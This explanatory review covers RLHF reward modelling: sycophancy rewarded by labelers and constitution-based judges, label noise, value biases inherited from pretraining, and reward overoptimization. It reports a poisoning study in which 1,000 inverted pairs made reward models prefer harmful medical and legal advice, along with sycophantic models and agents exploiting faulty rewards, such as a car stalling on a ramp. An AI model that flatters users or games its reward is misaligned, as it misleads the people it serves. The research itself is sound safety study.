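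OpenAI published no comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help if users come to regret bad advice. But the people in the conflict study wanted to return to the sycophantic AI, so a measure based on return visits could have the same bias.

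### AI labelers with written principles

Developers can replace human labelers with a language model that follows written principles, often called a constitution. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a model rewards in practice. The researchers turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them. Three language models each ranked a set of answers using the constitution and scored each answer on all 89 items. The researchers then fitted a weight to each item so that the weighted sum of the scores reproduced the rankings.

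The weight on sycophancy should have been negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS 20B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and positive for Gemma 3 12B. This means that when the other 88 rubric items were equal, Gemma's rankings favored more sycophantic answers, despite the constitution. The positive weight might partly reflect some pleasant quality that those items don't measure, but training on that reward would still encourage sycophancy.

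Because the weight was visible, the researchers could change it. They added a penalty on sycophancy, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and fine-tuned the models on these answers. They then asked each model to rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. This held even for arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the scoring of sycophancy was imprecise. The experiment used fixed sets of answers, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained with reinforcement learning would learn to get around the penalty.

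Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest how good principles can lead to rewards for sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model with 20 such rubrics and with 20 that favored the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, training with the first set led to inappropriate agreement 39.9% of the time and training with the second 36.9%, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. The effect is small, and the researchers had selected values likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, the difference went in both directions.

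A rubric can also block a bias in the labels if none of its items can express that bias. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favor job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models reproduced much of this bias. Policies trained with the rubric changed little, because the rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender should get which job.

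### Can a labeler's state bias the labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that labels may also depend on raters' passing states. Someone who has spent hours reading about abuse or suicide may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over those that offer advice. The paper calls a lasting change of this kind a rater state shift, and a rater state confound if it affects the recorded preference.

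Under this proposal, labelers' errors could all favor the same kind of answer, unlike errors from ordinary carelessness. Suppose strained labelers give 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even split becomes 53–47, which adds 0.12 to the margin. At β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, and checking agreement between labelers wouldn't reveal it if they were all under the same strain.

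These numbers are only illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such shifts among preference labelers. The evidence they cite comes mostly from content moderation, where researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain. Their audit would test, among other things, whether the preference for unconditional comfort grows with exposure to distressing material, but that test requires companies' internal records. Outsiders could test whether models are especially comforting on prompts about crisis or loss but not on neutral ones. However, a company might have designed its model to behave that way, so a positive result wouldn't identify the cause.

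### When the reward model and the label disagree

The usual accuracy score counts any disagreement between a reward model and a human label as the model's error. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined such disagreements in the HH-RLHF dataset. They compared a reward model trained on the dataset with an earlier version that had not seen it, and called a pair "aligned" if the model scored the human's choice higher. For a second opinion, they had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer as helpful or not and harmless or not, and derived a preference from these labels.

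| Effect of training on the pair | Share of all pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sides with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Became aligned | 26% | 74% |
| Stayed aligned | 48% | 86% |
| Stayed misaligned | 18% | 34% |
| Went from aligned to misaligned | 8% | 47% |

On the 18% of pairs that stayed misaligned, GPT-4 Turbo's preference matched the human label only about a third of the time. This doesn't show that most of these labels were wrong, because GPT-4 Turbo gave no preference on 73% of all pairs, and the agreement rates can only be this high if they exclude those pairs. If it gave a preference equally often in every group, misaligned pairs with a preference make up about 5% of the dataset, and those where it disagreed with the human label make up about 3%.

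The human may have been right even on those pairs. The two models may share a bias from similar pretraining data. The researchers also used one fixed rule to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas the human labelers had judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The researchers themselves found the two responses in many pairs hard to tell apart, so some labels may be neither right nor wrong.

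Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, went further and cleaned the dataset. GPT-4 judged each pair four times without regard to the original label. They kept a pair if at least three of the four verdicts agreed, whether or not those verdicts matched the human's choice. They dropped pairs with a two–two split, a toxic preferred answer, two identical answers or an empty one. Removing identical or empty answers is uncontroversial, but otherwise accuracy on the cleaned data measures agreement with GPT-4. The reward model Beaver-7B agreed with the cleaned labels on only 25% of one set of helpfulness pairs. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model had probably learned a different target rather than failed to learn one.

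*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports label error rates from very low to nearly 50% in public datasets. If half the labels were wrong at random, they would contain no information about which answer is better. The highest estimates therefore probably count some differences of taste as errors, and the paper notes that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

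*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. One of the best methods removed a pair if a majority of six public reward models contradicted its label. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to policies trained on the resulting data.

| Dataset | Original labels | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
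| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the disputed labels helped on all four datasets, but flipping them hurt on three. If the labels had simply been backwards, flipping them should have helped too. The models' votes seem better at finding doubtful pairs than at correcting their labels. The gains from removal may also be partly circular, because the reward model used to measure them may share preferences with the six that voted.

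### Are recorded preferences the only legitimate target?

One could object that a reward model can only be wrong about people's preferences. Overruling the labels replaces the judgement of many people with the developer's, or with GPT-4's. If users like supportive answers, perhaps the assistant should give them. This objection is convincing for a choice between two necklaces, since no fact could show that the labelers were mistaken.

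Recorded preferences depend on whom the developer asks and how. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters clearly favored agreement, while Community Alignment annotators did not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the datasets differ in their annotators, examples and instructions. Someone has to choose among these on grounds other than the labels themselves.

Labels can also be wrong by the labelers' own standards. A labeler who prefers an answer saying that muscle turns into fat, because they believe it, presumably wants a true answer. A developer can test this by showing labelers the relevant facts and asking again. If they change their minds, the first label was a mistake, and correcting it respects their preferences. If they still prefer the false answer because it is kinder, the disagreement is about values, and the developer needs another reason to overrule them.

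One such reason is that an answer can affect people who never get to label it. A user in a conflict might knowingly prefer to hear that they are right, but the other person also has an interest in whether the two of them reconcile.

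## Can a reward model acquire preferences that nobody labelled?

Labelers compare only a tiny share of the answers that a reward model will later score. Preference datasets are unlikely to include a comparison of "freedom" and "love" as the greatest thing in the world, yet a reward model gives each a score. Which one scores higher depends partly on the language model that the reward model was built from.

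Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the score as

r = u · h

where h is the language model's activation vector for the prompt and answer, and u is the final layer. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text, has shaped h before the first preference pair arrives. If a training step changes only u, then

change in u = step size × (1 − σ(margin)) × (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

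This also changes the score of every other answer, depending on how its h lines up with that difference. Suppose h has two numbers and is (1, 0) for the chosen answer and (0, 1) for the rejected one, and both answers start with the same score. With a step size of 1, u changes by (0.5, −0.5). If the language model represents "freedom" as (0.9, 0.1) and "love" as (0.5, 0.5), the score of "freedom" rises by 0.4 and that of "love" stays the same. In a language model with these two representations swapped, the same label raises the score of "love" instead. Real training also changes h, but Razin and colleagues find that the effect of a label on other answers still depends mainly on the language model's internal representations.

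### "Freedom" and "love"

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The vocabulary was about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

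That study couldn't show that the base model was responsible. Reward models with the same base ranked tokens more similarly, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for leaderboard rank. Three of the four Gemma models ranked above all the Llama models, so the effects of base model and leaderboard rank were hard to separate.

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested the base model's role more carefully. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success", "ability" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. For each reward model and prompt, they ranked the words by score and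 took the median rank of each group.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the reward models weren't simply giving certain words high scores whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

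The researchers also tested words for five moral values. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. These differences were expected to reverse on the negative prompts, but only the difference for care did. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher on both kinds of prompt, so those differences may reflect the words themselves rather than the values.

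### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the difference comes from the base models, it should be visible before any reward training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues checked how likely the smaller Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models were to write each word as an answer. They found the same pattern in the purely pretrained versions and in the instruction-tuned versions, which developers usually build reward models on.

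They then treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Direct preference optimization reads a reward from how training changed a policy's probabilities, and the same formula works for any two models. It gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain log ratio is misleading, though, because it can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, p for Gemma and q for Llama:

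½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

If Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 40%, the weighted log ratio is 0.47. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a larger log ratio, but its weighted value is almost zero. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure identified those words.

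"Freedom" distinguished Llama from Gemma more than any other of the 85,000-plus tokens they share. "Love" was second to last in the same ranking, just ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap tended to grow with model size.

### How far more labels reduce it

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained themselves from Llama and Gemma bases, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start. With about 77,000 pairs, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs on another dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, but largely removing it took about 100,000 pairs.

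That figure may not hold for other models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favored communion even more than the Gemma one, and the gap between it and the Llama model remained even with the most training data. Two public reward models built on different base models still differed clearly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers had used an extra training term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

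Labels may correct such preferences slowly partly because they seldom concern values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge whether answers in the UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF datasets supported, opposed or stayed neutral on issues like immigration and abortion. Chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same positions, and most pairs differed in length, tone or style. Such data don't fully determine a reward model's values, so the model's starting point helps determine them, as the pretraining seed did for Eisenstein and colleagues. Unlike the differences between seeds, though, the difference between Llama and Gemma has a consistent direction.

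The experiments show that the preference pairs didn't settle whether freedom or love matters more. They don't show that either ordering is wrong, because people differ on the question and there's no obvious reference reward for it. The experiments are also limited to one-word answers. The researchers argue that the difference in ordering will affect the policies that developers train, but they didn't train any.

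### Stereotypes and opinions with less certain origins

A reward model can also learn something from the labels that no labeler intended. In the 2025 study, several reward models gave very low scores to words for minority groups. The Llama-based model from the "freedom" example ranked "homosexuals" near the bottom of its vocabulary, among fragments of computer code. Christian, Kirk and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings of Wikipedia topics with those of volunteers on a website. Out of more than 7,000 topics, "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking and about 6,600th in the average model ranking. The researchers suspect labels for harmlessness are responsible. If most answers that mention a group are hateful and labelers rightly reject them, the reward model may learn to penalize the mention itself.

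A preference can also appear in a domain that the developer deliberately left out of the training data. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes reward models trained only to favor true statements, using data from which the researchers had excluded explicitly political content. In 11 of 12 cases, the reward models still scored left-leaning political statements higher on average than right-leaning ones. The cause could be an association from pretraining or some feature of the remaining data.

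Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that leading reward models score stereotypes lower than their opposites for race and religion, but higher for gender and profession. The average over all four categories can therefore be near zero, which makes a biased model look neutral. Safety labels may cover race and religion more thoroughly and leave older associations about gender and profession in place, but the study didn't test this explanation.

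In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the scores of several public reward models with answers to American opinion surveys. The models tended to match the same groups better, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and they matched people from the South with less formal education best. This consistency could come from similar pretraining text or similar preference data. How closely each model matched people overall is harder to interpret, because Elle turned the scores into probabilities without adjusting for scale. A model with small scores would therefore look like a population with evenly divided opinions.

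### A thousand inverted pairs

Training on a narrow subject can also change preferences on subjects absent from the training data. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where narrow harmful training makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, in language models trained to write insecure code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) tests whether it also happens in reward models.

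The researchers started with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model already trained on 26 million preference pairs. They then trained it on 1,000 more pairs of medical or financial advice, always labeling the harmful answer as the better one. In one pair, a parent writes that a two-year-old with a fever has just had a first seizure. The sound answer tells the parent to have the child seen that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to an emergency department. The researchers matched the two sets of answers for length and hedging. Half the harmful answers recommended something dangerous, and half discouraged something necessary. They also trained a control version of the model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound, labeling the politer one as better.

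The test used 799 new pairs from eight domains, written by a different language model. The table gives the results for the Llama-based reward model. The first two rows come from the paper's main results table.

| | Original | Politeness control | Medical training | Financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores harmful advice higher, eight domains | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Average margin in favor of harmful advice | −37.1 | −3.0 | +2.6 | +3.6 |
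| Scores harmful answer higher, open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| RewardBench 2, overall | 83.8% | not reported | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 96.3% | not reported | 85.3% | 89.8% |

(A later table in the paper, which compares reward models with language models, gives 95.5% instead of 97.6% for financial training. The figures for the eight domains are the same in both tables and average 97.6%.)

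After medical training, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 97% of legal pairs and 100% of home-safety pairs, but only 55% of relationship pairs, though none of the 1,000 labels concerned these subjects. A developer who looked only at overall RewardBench 2 scores would still have ranked both harmful versions above the unmodified Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, which scored 77.9%. That model changed in much the same way when Puri and Prakash trained it on the same pairs, scoring harmful advice higher 91.5% of the time after medical training and 95.7% after financial training.

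The reward models may have learned something narrower than a preference for harm. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model lost 7 to 11 points but still ranked most answers correctly. On the open-ended questions, how often it preferred the harmful answer depended on how much the question resembled a request for advice. After financial training, it scored the harmful answer higher 90% of the time on a question about a husband, but only 3% of the time on one about historical figures. Puri and Prakash note that their harmful answers tended to be more reassuring. A reward model that had learned to favor false reassurance would do badly on the eight advice domains and much better elsewhere. The training and test pairs also came from similar instructions, which makes such a shortcut more useful.

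The experiment covers only two reward models, each with 8 billion parameters and both from the same developer, and nearly every result comes from a single run. All 1,000 labels were inverted, so the experiment doesn't show what a few wrong labels among many correct ones would do. The setup more closely resembles sabotage, in which someone alters a public reward model and offers it for download.

### Compression and rotation

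Puri and Prakash also looked for what had changed inside the reward models. The score is the product of three quantities:

score = length of h × length of u × cos(angle between h and u)

In the Llama-based model, the two lengths stayed close to 145 and 1, so nearly all the change in the scores came from the angle. The score is positive when the angle is below 90° and negative when it is above 90°. The table shows the angles for the average sound answer and the average harmful answer, and the resulting scores.

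| Training | Angle, sound | Angle, harmful | Score, sound | Score, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Medical | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Financial | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

The first change is compression, in which the representations of sound and harmful answers moved much closer together, from 27.6° apart to between 3.5° and 4°. This also happened in the politeness control, so it doesn't require harmful data. The second change, a small rotation that brings harmful answers closer to u than sound ones, occurred only with harmful data. Compression came first. After 10 of 63 training steps, it had removed about 70% of the original difference in angle, while the reward model still ranked at least 92% of the pairs correctly. A rotation of a few degrees was then enough to reverse the ranking.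 Puri and Prakash haven't shown that compression is necessary for the reversal. Testing that would require training a model that keeps its original margins.

The final layer, u, turned by less than half a degree, so the new preferences came almost entirely from changes in the language model underneath. The researchers caution that a higher learning rate or longer training might have moved u more.

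Politeness training, which used no harmful data, left most of the ranking intact but cut the average margin on these pairs from 37 to 3. In training with a KL penalty, the smaller margin has about the same effect on such pairs as making the penalty twelve times as strong.

### The same pairs in a language model

Puri and Prakash trained the underlying language models on the same pairs, either by ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful answers alone or by direct preference optimization on both answers. They then checked which answer in each test pair the language model was more likely to write, adjusting for length. The table shows how often this was the harmful answer, alongside the reward models' results. Where there are two figures, the first is for medical training and the second for financial training.

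| Base | Before training | Fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8% | 54.2%, 56.1% | 66.8%, 71.2% | 87.6%, 97.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.5% | 46.3%, 47.4% | 30.0%, 30.9% | 91.5%, 95.7% |

The paper concludes that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. This may be because, as Razin and colleagues found, the implicit reward of direct preference optimization depends more on the exact words of an answer than a reward model does. What a language model learns from medical answers may therefore carry over less well to legal advice that is worded differently.

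However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because a language model's probabilities also reflect how natural a text sounds, and training has to overcome that before the order reverses. The implicit reward measures only how training changed the probabilities, so it would have been a fairer comparison with the reward model's score.

The language models' own answers changed much less than one would expect from these percentages. After fine-tuning, 1.2% to 8% of their answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned. After direct preference optimization, none of 800 answers were misaligned, even though the training had made the Llama model more likely to write the harmful answer in about two thirds of the test pairs.

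### Is this misalignment in the usual sense?

Researchers usually call an agent misaligned when it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scalar reward model doesn't pursue goals. It only assigns a number to a text, and doesn't act on that number or write the advice it scores highly. Calling it misaligned can therefore only mean that its ranking of texts, or the margins between their scores, are wrong compared with a reference. By that standard, the reward model with medical training is badly misaligned on legal advice, since almost any reference would rank the sound answers first.

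The difference affects how developers can find the fault. An agent might behave well in a test because it recognizes the test. A scalar reward model with fixed parameters gives the same text the same score in a test and in training, so a developer who tests the right texts will see the error. Choosing those texts is hard, because a developer whose suspicious data are all about medicine may not think to test legal advice. The distinction is less clear for generative judges, which reason before they give a verdict.

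A reward model causes harm only when someone uses its scores. Suppose a starting policy gives sound legal advice 99 times for every harmful answer, and the reward model scores the harmful answer 3.2 points higher, which is the average margin on legal questions after medical training. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of harmful advice by e^3.2, or about 25, and gives it 20% of the time. The same reward model can have this effect on every policy that developers train with it.

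Puri and Prakash didn't train a policy, so for their reward models this remains a prediction. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides more direct evidence that a policy can learn a harmful ordering from its reward. It trained policies by reinforcement learning, using a language model judge instructed to reward incorrect answers in a narrow domain. The policies became misaligned in other domains too, especially those without prior safety training.

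A reward model's preference doesn't always pass fully to the policy trained with it. Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. They trained reward models to favor one side and used them to train policies with proximal policy optimization. On immigration, the policy's share of supportive answers stayed the same when the labels favored support and fell by only 2 percentage points when they favored opposition. Direct preference optimization on the same support-favoring labels raised the share by 53 points. The researchers attribute the difference to the KL penalty, and weakening the penalty by lowering its coefficient, β, did allow larger changes.

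The penalty protects less against a preference that the policy and the reward model both inherited. Suppose a Llama-based policy already answers "freedom" twice as often as "love", and a Llama-based reward model scores "freedom" half a point higher. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy answers "freedom" 5.4 times as often as "love". A stronger penalty would bring the ratio back towards two to one, but not to an even split.

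## How much harm does an imperfect reward model do once a model is trained against it?

Even if a reward model's errors are random, it usually overrates its top-scoring answers. An answer can score high because it is good or because an error raised its score, and choosing the highest score selects for both.

### Selection on error

Suppose an answer's score is its reference reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An answer with a score of 3 could have a reference reward of 3 and no error. But a reference reward of 1.5 and an error of 1.5 is about 9.5 times as likely, because two fairly unusual values coincide more often than one very unusual value occurs. An answer that scores 3 above average is therefore, on average, only 1.5 better. More generally,

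expected reference reward = score × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the reference reward and E the variance of the error. If the errors' standard deviation doubles to 2, E is 4, and a score of 3 corresponds to an expected reference reward of only 0.6.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this effect regressional Goodhart in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

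Noise of this kind makes optimization less effective but not harmful. In the example, best-of-100 picks answers with an average score of 3.5 and an average reference reward of 1.8. Picking by the reference reward would raise that reward to 2.5. With best-of-10,000, the average reference reward rises to 2.7, so drawing more answers still helps. Averaging several reward models would also help, as long as their errors differ.

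This changes if huge errors are possible. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 20 to one random answer in 10,000 and scores the rest correctly. Best-of-100 rarely draws such an answer, so its average reference reward is still about 2.5. Best-of-100,000 almost always draws one and picks it. These answers are no better than average, so the gain drops to about zero. A strong enough KL penalty would prevent this. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes the overrated answers almost every time, but at β = 4 it writes them only 1.4% of the time. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls so slowly with their size that no penalty is strong enough. Some policies then reach extremely high scores at a small KL divergence without gaining any reference reward. The argument assumes that the errors are independent of quality.

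### Systematic errors

Errors can also follow a pattern that training reinforces. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, and training collapsed.

Suppose an answer with t apologies has a reference reward of t − 0.25t², because one or two apologies for an earlier mistake are welcome and more are annoying. The reward model was trained only on answers with few apologies and gives each answer a score of t. The score and the reference reward both rise up to two apologies, so the reward model ranks ordinary answers correctly. The reference reward then falls to zero at four apologies and −3 at six, while the score keeps rising. Random noise wouldn't produce this pattern, because it doesn't push every answer in the same direction.

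Gao and colleagues call failures on unfamiliar answers "extremal Goodhart". They expect that these failures, rather than noise, were the main reason the reference reward fell in their experiment.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of its labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy's answers against each smaller model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

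As optimization went on, the small model's score kept rising, while the reference reward first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gain in reference reward:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient a describes the initial benefit of optimization, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors erode it. The researchers fitted both coefficients separately for each method.

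With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1 and returns to zero at d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the gain peaks at about 147 answers and returns to zero at about 24 million. With these coefficients, a developer who drew a few hundred answers would pass the peak but lose almost none of the gain.

With the same two coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at d = 20 and fall more slowly afterwards. But reinforcement learning's actual coefficients come from a separate fit, so this doesn't make it safer. In the experiment, it used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted reference reward against the small model's score instead of KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how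 hard different methods optimize.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. They have less confidence in the reinforcement learning formula near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could be optimized against them further before the reference reward fell. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its reference reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

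Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had no higher reference reward than policies trained without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Collecting new labels during training should help more. Suppose a developer retrains the reward model k times and lets the policy move a distance of d/k each time. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

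k × (d/k) × (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With b = 0.25 and d = 4, four rounds would add about 1.4 to the gain. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curves but didn't test it. Retraining doesn't change the term containing a, so the loss from random noise would remain.

The experiment compares the small reward models only with the large one, so it doesn't measure the gap between the large one and what people want.

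### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget K, which is the largest KL divergence that training may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

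The argument gives two upper limits, one of which comes from the KL budget. If reference rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of n random answers is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, and selecting it takes a KL divergence of about log n. With a budget of K, no policy can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations on average, which is 2 for K = 2 and 4 for K = 8.

The labels set the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the theory assumes that the comparisons give no information about other answers. At most, the labels can identify the best of those 2M answers, which is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. If only a fraction p of the answers are suitable for a given prompt, the 2M in this formula becomes 2pM.

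Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-designed dataset can come close to these limits. For instance, a developer with 5,000 comparisons can rank 100 answers by comparing every pair. The number of answers ranked this way grows only as the square root of the number of comparisons, so when there are many comparisons, the guaranteed gain can fall short of the upper limit by a factor of up to √2.

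To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the reference. It labeled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. For each trained model, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average reference reward that best-of-n reached for any n.

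For the smallest reward model, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. √(log M) also fitted best for the two larger reward models, at 98.9% and 97.2%. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fit was looser, at 95% to 96%, and log M did slightly better for the smallest model. The data clearly show strongly diminishing returns, but they barely distinguish between the two logarithmic formulas.

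More labels therefore allow more optimization, but the gain is slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by just 40%. The KL budget should grow in proportion to log M, and each doubling of the data adds roughly 0.35 to 0.69 to the useful budget, based on the theory's lower and upper limits. If best-of-100 works best with 10,000 comparisons, a developer with 20,000 might draw 140 to 200 answers. The developer still has to find the starting figure, here 100 answers, by testing, because it can't be derived from the theory.

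Several simplifications limit these conclusions. The theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, but real reward models are useful because labels on some answers help them judge others. In the experiment, the reference scores were not quite normally distributed and had a longer tail of bad answers for the prompts the researchers examined. The researchers used no human labels, and instead of training policies with reinforcement learning, they approximated its result by giving more weight to high-scoring answers among the 8,192. This method can't reveal failures on answers the starting policy would hardly ever write.

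The theory also doesn't predict how much is lost by optimizing too far. Its guarantee assumes an ideal reward model, which scores each answer at its expected reference reward given the labels. With such a model, the gain levels off as K grows but never falls. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models that are not ideal.

### Earlier evidence from games and simulators

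Researchers had observed the basic problem before anyone fitted these curves. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games from comparisons between short clips of play. Normally, the reward model kept learning from new comparisons as the agent improved. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the real game score, so mistaken labels couldn't explain failures in those experiments.

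The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run for each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, although a fully trained reward model should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score fell. The researchers found persistent exploitation of this kind only with frozen reward models. When labeling continued, the annotator could mark an exploit as bad once the agent used it often enough to appear in the clips.

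In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied hand-written rewards. They built nine faulty ones for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing a diabetic patient's blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the faults into three kinds and trained agents of increasing size on each reward.

| Kind of fault | Example | True reward fell as agents grew | Fell abruptly |
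|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right goals with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 | 1 |
| Ontological: a different quantity stands in for the goal | Average speed instead of commute time | 3 of 4 | 2 |
| Scope: the right quantity, measured in too small an area | Speed measured only near a merge | 1 of 1 | 1 |

In the average-speed example, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. Small agents merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, agents stopped the car on the ramp instead. This let the many cars already on the highway keep moving fast, which raised the average speed, but the average commute became longer because the stopped car never arrived. This change was hard to predict from the results of smaller agents.

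Most of the faulty rewards correlated positively with the true reward, even when measured on the behavior of fully trained agents, but some of them led to exploitation anyway. A faulty reward can correlate with the true reward across an agent's usual behavior and still give a high score to an unusual behavior that the true reward scores low.

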